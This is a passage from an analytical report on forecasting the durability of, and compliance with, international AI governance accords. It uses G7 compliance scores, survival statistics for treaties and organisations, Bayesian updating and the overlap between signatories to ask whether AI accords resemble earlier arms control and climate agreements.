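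The average score also rose between the two reports for each of the four previous summits, by four to six points. The five summits ranked in the same order in the interim report as in the later one, with 2023 highest, followed by 2024, then 2021 and 2022 in a tie, then 2025.

The 160 individual scores show which cases moved.

| Score in December 2025 | Number | Full by June 2026 | Partial by June 2026 | None by June 2026 |
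|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 92 | 91 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial compliance or work in progress | 56 | 15 | 41 | 0 |
| No compliance | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A member that had complied fully by December almost always kept that score. The exception was the United States, which fell from full compliance to none on the promise about peace in the Middle East. Only 27% of the partial scores became full ones, so "work in progress" at the halfway point was a weak predictor of completion by the next summit. None of the 12 non-compliance scores rose to full compliance.

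Some of this stability comes from the method. The final report covers the whole year, so an action that earned full marks in December still counted in June. The group also revises scores when new material turns up, so some of the apparent progress may reflect evidence that the analysts missed the first time.

Members delivered on some promises much faster than others. By December, all eight had full marks for investment in quantum technology, but only two had them for protecting data and communications networks against future quantum computers. By June, six had full marks for protecting networks, and the score had risen from 63% to 88%. Counting the late members as failures would have put full compliance at 25% instead of 75%. No member had full marks for the minerals roadmap in either report.

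Applying the same delay correction to all AI promises would be a mistake. After six months, a promise to support something governments already fund needs almost no correction, while a promise that requires new technical work may need a large one. Even then, the correction can't be used to tell whether that promise will be kept late or never.

### What two quiet years rule out

The natural unit for durability is the accord-year, which is one accord observed for one year. Twelve accords observed for two years each provide 24 accord-years, close to the total of about 22 that the eleven real accords had accumulated by early December 2026.

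Suppose no accord has ended or lost a party in those 24 accord-years. If the yearly chance of such an exit (the hazard) is a constant λ, the probability of seeing none in T accord-years is exp(−λT). That probability is at least 5% only if λ is no more than about 3/T, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. For 24 accord-years, this upper limit is 3/24, or 12.5% a year.

Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, its origin is unknown, but medical journals have discussed it since 1975. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* describes a method for events per patient-year that leaves 2.5% at each end, which would raise the upper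 limit for the accords to 15.4%.

Either limit is very weak. At a hazard of 12.5% a year, only 29% of accords would get through ten years without an exit.

| Hazard per year | Chance of no exit in 24 accord-years | Share of accords with no exit in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 93% | 97% |
| 1% | 79% | 90% |
| 3% | 49% | 74% |
| 12.5% | 5% | 29% |

The absence of exits so far does little to distinguish between the hazards that a forecaster would seriously consider. It is 93% likely if the hazard is 0.3% and 49% likely if it is 3%, so it favours the lower figure by only 1.9 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 66%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 111 accord-years without an exit, or more than nine years of observing the same twelve accords.

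### Combining the silence with history

A Gamma distribution can serve as the prior for a hazard λ, as the Beta distribution did for success rates. Its height at λ is proportional to λᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βλ), and its mean is α/β. Here α acts as a count of earlier exits and β as the number of earlier accord-years. After k exits in T new accord-years, Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + k, β + T). Statisticians call this the gamma-Poisson update because it assumes that exits follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events.

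A prior of one exit per 100 accord-years can be written as Gamma(1,100). Its mean of 1% a year is close to the crude rate at which the American agreements in Nyarko's data ended. After 24 accord-years without an exit, the distribution becomes Gamma(1,124), and the expected exit rate falls from 1% to 0.81% a year. The probability that a given accord goes ten years without an exit, which is (β/(β + 10))ᵅ for a Gamma(α,β) distribution, rises from 91% to 93%.

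One exit would have had a much larger effect, producing a Gamma(2,124) distribution with a mean hazard of 1.6%, about double the hazard after two years without an exit.

The prior's confidence matters as well as its mean, just as the prior weight mattered in the earlier calculations. Gamma(10,1000) also has a mean of 1%, but 24 accord-years without an event lower that mean only to 0.98%.

A forecaster could also try to do without historical base rates. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the chance of no events in a further period t, after a period T without any, as 1/(1 + t/T). The formula corrects a flaw in Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials. Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how finely one divides time. After ten years without an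 earthquake, it puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67% if each decade counts as one trial and 52% if each year does.

With 24 accord-years of observation, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a particular accord a 71% chance of going ten years without an exit, compared with 93% using the historical prior. They warn that the formula performs particularly badly when there is reason to expect a long wait before the event and the observation period has been short. Both conditions apply to AI accords, so 93% is the better starting point.

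An accord can also survive a party's exit. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally lead to an organisation's end, because most organisations can survive without any one member and the remaining members may band together. A forecaster should therefore use separate hazard rates for an accord losing a party and for the accord ending.

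### Why the hazard changes over time

The calculations assumed that the hazard is the same every year, which is unlikely. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. Chances of survival fell fastest over the first three decades and levelled off at around fifty years.

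But organisations were more likely to end in their second decade than in their first. Forty-seven organisations, or 8.4% of all those founded, ended within ten years, a hazard of about 0.9% a year. About 64 more ended in their second decade, at least 12% of those that had reached it. Coding may account for part of the difference, because an organisation that simply becomes inactive is counted as dead only after ten inactive years. Still, these figures don't suggest that organisations are past the greatest risk once they survive their first few years.

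An organisation's survival depended on the historical period as well as its age. In the 1980s, 5% of existing organisations ended, compared with 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War, and 29% in the 1940s. Two uneventful years are therefore weak evidence of how an accord would fare in a crisis. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count for the First World War suggests that an organisation's subject also matters. Only 2 of 19 technical organisations failed to survive the war, compared with 6 of 10 economic ones and both security ones. This is mildly encouraging for the network of AI evaluators, whose work is mostly technical, and less so for accords on military AI.

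Changes within governments also raise the hazard. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) covers 304 military alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. A substantial change in a member's political institutions since the alliance began raised the hazard of early termination by 53%, and a change of more than 10% in a member's relative power raised it by 88%. If the base hazard is 1% a year, it rises to about 1.5% and 1.9% respectively.

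The political variable measures changes such as a democracy becoming more autocratic, so the 53% doesn't apply to an ordinary election. However, a change of leader can be enough to make a country leave an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018 under a new president.

An accord is also at risk when it first requires a member to do something burdensome. Leeds and Savun distinguish the continuing burdens of an alliance, such as joint planning, from those that arise only if a war begins. AI accords also have burdens that arise only in certain circumstances. A government can easily promise to publish its evaluation findings when it has none that would embarrass a national company, but the promise isn't really tested until it does.

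Some accords also have an end date, so their risk of ending is low for years and then jumps when that date arrives. About 70% of the alliances specified a term or conditions for ending, and those that did were much more likely to end through renegotiation. Leeds and Savun treat scheduled endings and replacements as censored when they estimate the risk of violation, and a forecaster can do the same. A change of name alone shouldn't count as an ending either. If it did, the AI evaluation network would be recorded as having ended when it took its current name.

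If the hazard of exit is 0.5% a year for an accord's first two years and 3% a year afterwards, 78% of accords will reach year ten without an exit. A forecaster who projected the first two years forward would expect 95%. The chance of seeing no exits among twelve accords in their first two years would be 89%, so the early record would give forecasters almost no warning of the later rise.

### Accords that lapse silently

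All these calculations assume that outsiders would notice an exit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a study reports no side effects, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Accord-years measure how many accords were followed and for how long, but not how thoroughly anyone looked for exits.

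Even formal organisations often disappear without an announcement. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 48 of the 218 endings (22%) were through disuse. Those organisations had founding treaties, and many presumably had budgets and staff whose absence someone could notice. Most AI declarations have none of these, so the share that lapses unannounced is probably much higher.

The rule of three can allow for lapses that outsiders miss. If they notice a fraction d of real lapses over T accord-years, the upper limit on the hazard becomes 3/(dT). With 24 accord-years and only one lapse in five noticed, the limit rises from 12.5% to 62.5% a year, which rules out almost no plausible rate.

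For declarations, looking for activity works better than waiting for an exit. A forecaster can record each year whether the signatories met, published something or spent money under the accord, and treat a long gap as a probable lapse. How long the gap should be is a matter of judgement. Members of the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed in 2012, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that most organisations inactive for more than ten years stay inactive. Ten years is too long to wait for AI accords, so a forecaster might use two and accept that some accords counted as lapsed will revive.

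### Past agreements after their first three years

If agreements that started well usually continued well, the short AI record would be more informative than the accord-years suggest. A few well-known agreements are a rough check on this.

| Agreement | Took effect | Later trouble | Years after taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | A defector exposed a secret Soviet weapons programme in 1989 | 14 |
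| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | 1996 | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists after invading Ukraine in 2022 | About 26 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011 | 6 |
| New START | 2011 | The United States first formally accused Russia of non-compliance in 2023 | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | The United States withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

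Four of the five treaties looked sound after three years. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying case, because the Soviet programme had been running since 1973 and eventually employed more than 50,000 people. The convention had no inspections, so its clean early record reflected a lack of information. New START did have inspections, and its early record was probably accurate. Relations between the United States and Russia changed later, and Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation.

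The Iran deal failed in a different way. Inspectors found that Iran kept complying at first after the United States withdrew, and it reduced its compliance only as American sanctions intensified. Someone who had watched only Iran's compliance would have missed the main threat to the deal, which came from the United States.

These cases can't show how often agreements fail after a good start, because each was included for something that went wrong. Kyoto is on the list because Canada withdrew. The other four come from *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which selected security agreements that might hold lessons for AI and looked for non-compliance in each. The list leaves out the Montreal Protocol, which started quietly and continued to succeed. Three of the five cases (the Biological Weapons Convention, Kyoto and New START) are also binding treaties, unlike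 most AI accords.

The cases suggest, roughly, that a quiet start is only weak evidence that an agreement will last. If every lasting agreement has three quiet years at the start, and so do four in five of those that later run into trouble, then a quiet start favours lasting by only 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1. That would raise a 60% forecast that an agreement will last to 65%. If only three in five troubled agreements started quietly, the same 60% forecast would rise to 71%.

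Five hand-picked cases can't show which figure is closer. Finding out would require a set of agreements chosen without regard to outcomes, such as every arms control agreement from a single decade, with a record of how each was doing after three years and after ten.

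## Allowing for accords that share signatories

The corrections for time still treated each AI accord as an independent trial, even though the same governments keep signing them. Eight texts from 2023 to 2026 illustrate the overlap: the G7's Hiroshima Process, the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi and San Francisco, the latest REAIM text on military AI, and the two texts from Paris. Japan joined all eight, so a change in its policy could affect every one of them. Canada, France and the United Kingdom each joined seven, the United States five and China three.

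The accords also build on each other. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signatories promised to meet again. That meeting took place in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU announced their ambition to develop a network of AI safety institutes. At its launch that November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as "affirming and building on" the Seoul text.

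Two of the three successes in the AI record are steps in one diplomatic process. If South Korea had cancelled its summit, both promises might have failed. The third success, the Hiroshima Process, came from the G7, whose members all signed in Seoul too. The 2026 Paris Declaration also relies on the network to make evaluation results more comparable, so the planned repository would probably suffer if the network shut down.

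### What the 2025 change of US administration touched

The change of US administration in January 2025 is the clearest example of one event affecting several accords. The US had joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, the evaluation network and the first two REAIM texts under the previous president, and its record since the change has been mixed.

| Text or decision | Date | US position |
|---|---|---|
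| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Declined |
| G7 statement on AI and prosperity | June 2025 | Agreed |
| G7 work plan on energy and AI | October 2025 | Agreed |
| Renaming of the evaluation network | December 2025 | Still a member |
| Third REAIM text on military AI | February 2026 | Declined |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Not a signatory |
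| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Signed |

The US joined or stayed in five of the eight accords. Someone who had seen only its refusal in Paris would have overestimated the damage, since four months later, by Kirton's account, President Trump was "fully on board" with the G7 statement. The two decisions of February 2026, made two weeks apart, went in opposite directions.

The subject of each text probably explains some of this. Bletchley's signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas the G7 (2025) leaders wrote mainly about innovation and adoption. Kirton counts 47 commitments in the G7 statement, and only eight recognised any risks. But Trump also backed the G7's 24 commitments on AI in 2018, 21 of which dealt with risks. Kirton credits the later shift in emphasis to Canada, which hosted both summits, so a forecaster can't infer what the US will sign just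 from who is president.

The UK also refused to sign the Paris statement, but probably for a separate reason. The UK had no change of government that winter. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that a British government spokesperson complained that the text was not practical enough and contained little on global governance. The UK later endorsed the REAIM text that the US declined.

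The evaluation network survived, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists the US among its members. The network dropped "safety" from its name, and the UK became its coordinator.

An event in one country can also change what other countries do. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quotes attendees at the REAIM conference in Spain as saying that tension between the US and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) gives 61 supporters for the previous text. The new one began with 35. It had 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, and *A Coruña Declaration*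 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45. The RSIS commentary also points to worsening relations between the US and China and to a delay that slowed the process's momentum, so the change in Washington can't explain the whole drop.

Schmidt measured a spillover of this kind for treaties. After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years than comparable states outside the treaty did. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. When the abandoned treaty concerned security or economics, the effect extended to agreements on other subjects. The effect is modest, which is a reason not to assume that one departure will cause other agreements to fail.

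All of this evidence is about joining accords. A government can decline to sign a new accord without breaking its earlier promises, so how far the change in Washington will affect whether promises are kept is a matter of judgement.

### Measuring the overlap

A simple measure of overlap is the number of signatories that two accords share, divided by the number of distinct signatories across both. The Seoul list comes from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) and the latest Paris list from the Government of the Netherlands. Four of the 16 distinct signatories (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) are on both lists, an overlap of 25%.

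For the 2025 Paris statement, the table uses the first list of 60 signatories, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). For New Delhi, it uses the 92 endorsers named by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The EU counts as one signatory throughout.

| Pair of accords | Shared | Distinct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul 2024 and the evaluation network | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 | 52 | 100 | 52% |
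| New Delhi 2026 and REAIM 2026 | 39 | 98 | 40% |
| Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024 | 11 | 29 | 38% |
| Bletchley 2023 and Paris 2025 | 23 | 66 | 35% |
| Seoul 2024 and Paris 2026 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Paris 2026 and San Francisco 2026 | 2 | 17 | 12% |

Governments signed both accords in the last pair in the same month, but only Japan and the UK joined both. This makes the two closer to independent trials than Bletchley and Seoul are.

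The overlap percentage can be low even for closely connected accords when one list of signatories is much longer than the other. Every Seoul signatory had also signed at Bletchley, yet the overlap is only 38%. Seven of the nine governments in the 2026 Paris Declaration had endorsed the New Delhi text, yet that overlap is 7%. The share of the smaller accord's members that also belong to the larger one is therefore worth checking.

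Some signatories also matter more than others. The UK coordinates the evaluation network, so a British withdrawal would probably harm the Paris repository more than the loss of a signatory with no evaluation institute would. The overlap in signatories shows how easily one government's decision could affect both accords, but it doesn't measure the correlation between their outcomes.

### The effective number of accords

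We write that correlation as ρ, scoring each accord 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 60% of accords succeed in the long run and ρ is zero, learning that one accord succeeded leaves the chance for another at 60%. If ρ is instead 0.3, the chance for the second accord is 72% when the first succeeded and 42% when it failed. The gap between those two chances always equals ρ, which makes it easier to judge whether a proposed value is sensible.

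The average of n independent outcomes, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of accords is the number of independent accords whose average would have the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If some pairs are more closely linked than others, the formula uses the average correlation across all pairs. The effective number, n_eff, then replaces n in the earlier weight, which becomes n_eff/(n_eff + m). The table uses the earlier example, in which 9 of 12 AI accords succeed, the historical rate is 60% and the prior weight m is 10.

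| ρ | Chance for a second accord if the first succeeded / failed | Effective number | Weight on the AI record | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% / 60% | 12 | 55% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 64% / 54% | 5.7 | 36% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 68% / 48% | 3.8 | 27% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 72% / 42% | 2.8 | 22% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 80% / 30% | 1.8 | 16% | 62% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, removes more than half of the information. The forecast changes less than its uncertainty, because the two records were only 15 points apart. The 95% range widens from 48% to 85% with independent accords to about 36% to 86% with ρ at 0.3. That is barely narrower than the range before considering the AI accords.

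Signing more accords adds only limited independent evidence, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With ρ at 0.3, even a hundred accords would count as only 3.3 independent ones.

The real record is even smaller. It has three results, all from closely related groups of governments. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5 independent results, and with m at 10 the weight on the AI record falls from 23% to 13%.

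The ρ in the formula should cover only the additional correlation that comes from shared signatories and events. The pooling model already assumes that AI accords share an unknown success rate of their own, and with m at 10 this alone creates a correlation of 1/(m + 1), or about 0.09, between any two of them. Including that correlation in ρ would count it twice.

### Choosing a value for ρ

Twelve accords are too few to estimate ρ usefully. Nine successes could reflect a true rate of 75%, or a true rate of 60% and a favourable few years that helped all twelve. Telling these apart requires several separate groups of accords, to see whether results vary more between groups than they would by chance. Dividing the twelve into four groups of three would give an estimate with a standard error of about a third, so an estimate of 0.2 would be compatible with both no correlation and a very strong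 one. With three successes and no failures, there is no variation to analyse.

A forecaster can instead ask what would have to be true for ρ to be high. Suppose there is a probability q that a major event hits all the accords. The success rate is b if it does and a if it doesn't, with an overall average of p. Then

ρ = q(1 − q)(a − b)² / (p(1 − p)).

If the event has an even chance of happening and the success rate averages 60%, a fall in that rate from 70% to 50% implies a ρ of only 0.04. A fall from 80% to 40% implies 0.17, and one from 90% to 30% implies 0.38. A ρ of 0.5 would require a fall from about 95% to 25%. A change of administration after which the US remained in five of eight texts doesn't look nearly that destructive, though a war between major powers might be.

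The signature lists suggest similar values. Suppose that an accord's outcome is the average of its members' efforts and that the only connection between accords is each government's tendency to behave consistently. If the correlation between one government's efforts under two accords is r, then the correlation between the accords is

ρ = r × k / √(n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of signatories and k is the number they share. If r is 0.3, the formula gives 0.12 for Seoul and the 2026 Paris Declaration and 0.21 for the 2025 Paris statement and New Delhi. The 0.3 is a guess, and the formula ignores both common events and the greater importance of some governments.

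On these calculations, 0.1 to 0.3 seems a fair range for AI accords in general. It makes sense to calculate the forecast at both ends, or at 0.2 if only one figure is possible. A value of 0.5 is more suitable for accords that are steps in the same process, as Bletchley and Seoul were.

### Accords, promises or governments

Counting promises instead of accords would enlarge the sample by less than the number of promises suggests. The G7's 2025 statement alone would supply 47 cases, but the same leaders agreed to all of them on the same day. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 47 promises would be worth 3.2 independent ones.

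Counting each government's performance separately creates the same problem. The G7 Research Group's latest scores cover eight members and 20 promises, and 66% of the 160 scores are full compliance. If the members' scores were independent, all eight would comply fully with a given promise only about 4% of the time, so we would expect this less than once in 20 promises. It happened four times, probably because some promises are easy for every member.

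A correlation of about 0.25 between members' scores on the same promise would explain those four cases, though with so few cases, values from about 0.04 to 0.6 are also compatible with them. At 0.25, eight scores on one promise carry as much information as 2.9 independent scores. The 32 scores for the four AI promises since 2023 would then be equivalent to about 12 independent scores, and fewer still if a government that keeps one AI promise tends to keep the others.

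The unit should match the question. The Paris repository is a joint product, so it is most naturally compared with whole accords that promised something similar. A forecaster could reasonably score the whistleblower channels country by country. In either case, ρ has to be the correlation between units of the chosen kind. For most AI declarations, the accord is the safest default, because it keeps one long text or one popular summit from dominating the count.

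### Separate effects for signatory, accord and year

A single ρ treats every pair of accords alike. A fuller model gives each source of correlation its own term. For government g, accord i and year t, it sets the log-odds of keeping a promise to

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + s_g + a_i + y_t.

Here μ is the overall average, s_g is how reliable the government is, a_i is how easy the accord is to keep, and y_t is how favourable the year was. The model again uses partial pooling, this time for governments, accords and years. It treats each set of effects as draws from a bell curve around zero and estimates how widely each set varies.

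To fit the US case, a forecaster would have to add a term to the model for a particular government in a particular period. The US behaved differently after its administration changed, but the change didn't make 2025 a bad year for every government. Estimating the extra term requires still more data.

A dozen yes-or-no results are too few to estimate this many unknowns, because the answer would depend mostly on assumptions about how widely the effects vary. The model is worth using when someone has scored many governments on many promises over several years, as the G7 Research Group has. It is also useful for questions about one government, or about an accord whose members have very different records.

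In that last case, shared signatories can help, because they make the AI record more informative about a new accord with the same members, though less informative about AI accords in general. Japan's conduct under seven other texts is some guide to what it will do about the Paris repository. There is no such guide for Bahrain or Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration but appear on none of the other seven lists.

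### Exits also cluster in the historical record

The same correction applies to the historical record. One exit makes others more likely, so Schmidt based the main analysis on only the 222 initial exits, or one for every 2.6 unilateral exits.

This doesn't show that most later exits were imitations. A second state may leave a treaty decades after the first, for its own reasons. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that contagion is unusual in international organisations and that the vast majority of exits are one-offs. Clusters usually occur because one country is leaving several organisations. Canada, for example, left three in the early 2010s after passing an austerity budget.

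They do find that a powerful state's departure makes others more likely to follow. After the UK left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017. Those eight may not have been imitating the UK, though, since several members can share the same complaint. For example, several countries left the International Whaling Commission over its 1982 moratorium without any of them taking the lead.

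Political upheaval produces larger clusters. Withdrawals peaked in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and again in 1949–1952, when eight Eastern European countries left global bodies such as the World Health Organization. Counting each departure as independent evidence of how often states leave would give these two crises too much weight.

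The United States appears repeatedly in any such count. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the US withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation, and finds that they are not confined to recent years or to unilateralist leaders. One organisation can account for several cases. The US left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003, then left in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

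In January 2026, the US announced in a single memorandum that it planned to leave 66 international bodies. Adding all 66 to the 387 withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted between 1914 and 2022 would raise the total by 17% because of one decision. Most of the 66 wouldn't qualify, because only a handful are formal intergovernmental organisations and the US isn't a member of some of the others.

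Clustering weakens the treaty record less than the AI record because the treaty record is much larger. If Schmidt's 572 exits carry as much information as 222 independent ones, the 95% range around the 0.77% exit rate widens from 0.71–0.83% to 0.67–0.87%, which would hardly affect any forecast. The correction matters more for small sets of cases, such as the 37 European arms control agreements, many of which involved the same rivals.

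The treaty record covers 65 years and several upheavals, so the effects of any one government or crisis partly average out, whereas the AI accords all date from the same four years. Another dozen declarations in 2027 would add little evidence, because mostly the same governments would sign them and the same events would affect them. We would probably learn more by watching the existing accords through a few more changes of government.

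## Deciding whether AI accords are a class of their own

The pooling calculations treated AI as one more field of agreement, whose success rate differs from the historical average about as much as any other field's does. Many people who work on AI would reject that assumption. If AI is so unlike missiles or carbon emissions that the historical rate is the wrong starting point, correcting for time and shared signatories doesn't solve the problem.

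### A version of the claim that could turn out false

AI and nuclear weapons differ in many ways, but only the differences that change the chance of the outcome matter to a forecast. If there are none, the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the forecast unchanged.

AI accords as a group are plainly not exchangeable with treaties as a group, because most AI accords aren't binding, ask for little and have no inspectors. But the same is true of a great many older accords, so the claim worth testing is narrower. Take an AI accord and an older one with the same binding force, depth of promise, verification and kind of membership. Does knowing that one of them concerns AI still change its chance of success? As an equation for the log-odds of success, this is

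log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + β₁ × binding + β₂ × depth + β₃ × verification + β₄ × membership + γ × AI

where "AI" is 1 for an AI accord and 0 for any other. If γ is zero, AI accords are exchangeable with older ones once the other four features are known. If γ is far from zero, they are a class of their own.

Nobody has the data to estimate γ properly. The G7's scores come closest, because the same eight members made AI promises and other promises at the same summit, in the same non-binding form, and the same group of analysts checked them. In the 2025 round, members complied fully in 12 of 16 cases for the two AI promises (75%) and in 94 of 144 for the rest (65%). Even if all the scores were independent, the gap of 10 points would have a standard error of about 12, so AI promises could be anywhere from 13 points harder to keep than the others to 32 points easier. The comparison also doesn't control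 for depth, and both AI promises were easy ones.

### Why AI might be different

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works stress five differences: AI is software, it develops unusually fast, private industry dominates it, compliance is hard to verify, and states don't agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

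Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating mistakes such as the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way of cementing American dominance. Hatz seems right, but none of these uses provides a base rate. People can learn from a failed plan even if its circumstances never recur, but a base rate is useful only if the past cases resemble the new one in whatever drives the outcome. The 43 works therefore provide little evidence for either a higher or a lower γ.

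The role of private developers is probably the best reason to expect a difference. A government that promises to limit its missiles can order its army to comply, but a promise about frontier models depends on companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a company, unlike an army, can move to a laxer jurisdiction. They mention that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked Brussels in 2025 to delay its AI law. They are unsure how much weight this deserves, since tougher inspections didn't reduce membership in arms control treaties.

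Arms control has dealt with private ownership before, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 restricts chemicals that companies make and use, and it requires each member to set up a national authority to ensure compliance. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the convention's executive council reserves some seats for the states with the most advanced chemical industries in their regions. AI companies may be harder to inspect because inspectors earn much less than the engineers who build frontier AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI.

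They also contrast the speed of the two fields. The chemical convention's inspection rules from 1997 largely still work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Older agreements have had milder versions of this problem, such as New START with hypersonic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention with synthetic biology. Speed matters most for promises with technical content. Governments can hold a meeting however fast AI changes, but a standard format for evaluation findings could be out of date before they agree on it.

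The difficulty of inspecting software is a weaker argument for a separate class, because the equation already includes verification. An AI accord without inspections should be compared with the many older agreements that had none. AI may also be easier to inspect than it looks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers rules on training large models and ways to check compliance using mechanisms built into the chips. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems could be reduced to ones that states have already managed in nuclear arms control.

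That conclusion holds only if someone develops inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable cost, and states build a limited system that they can expand later. The nuclear record gives some support for starting small. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, but each had a weaker predecessor. Early nuclear safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system.

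Commercial and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. Yet biology has much the same problem, as Wan and colleagues point out. Civilian equipment can be used for weapons work in both fields, and the major powers that blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected to the protocol partly because it might expose commercial secrets and partly because violators could still hide their work.

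If military AI resembles biological weapons, that supports a low base rate for AI accords rather than a new class for them. People who call AI different often mean that AI accords differ from the typical treaty, and a forecaster can account for that by comparing them with an atypical one.

### Why it might not be

The argument against a separate class is that the same foreign ministries negotiate AI accords and other agreements, and the same parliaments, agencies and elections decide what happens afterwards. The lack of any significant link between a treaty's design and its ratification gap is consistent with this. If domestic politics explains the gap, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect, the Council of Europe's AI convention faces much the same obstacles as an arms treaty. They already see the same pattern in AI, with broad agreement on declarations and much less on implementation.

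This evidence is weaker than it looks. Failing to find a relationship doesn't prove that there is none, especially since a handful of treaties account for most of the gap. None of the tests compared AI with anything else, and ratification is only one outcome. A parliament might treat an AI treaty like any other, but companies might still resist it in ways no arms manufacturer has.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), another Uppsala analysis, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance. START I, the first American and Soviet treaty to cut strategic nuclear arms, scored highest, at 59. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory,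 scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of the negotiations rather than to the danger of the weapons.

If they are right, how unusual AI is as a technology should matter less than who is negotiating and how much the parties trust each other. But they didn't score political conditions as they scored verification, so this interpretation of the exceptions is untested.

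A well-designed treaty can also fail because of politics. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The convention's organisation had inspectors and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. The same could happen to an AI treaty, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Whether AI accords are a class of their own seems to depend on what they promise. Convening meetings, setting up bodies and ratifying treaties are ordinary government business, so there is little reason to expect γ to be large for those promises. A separate class is much more plausible for promises to control what private developers build. The Paris repository is somewhere in between, because governments can create it themselves but depend on companies for any interesting content.

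### The reference class problem

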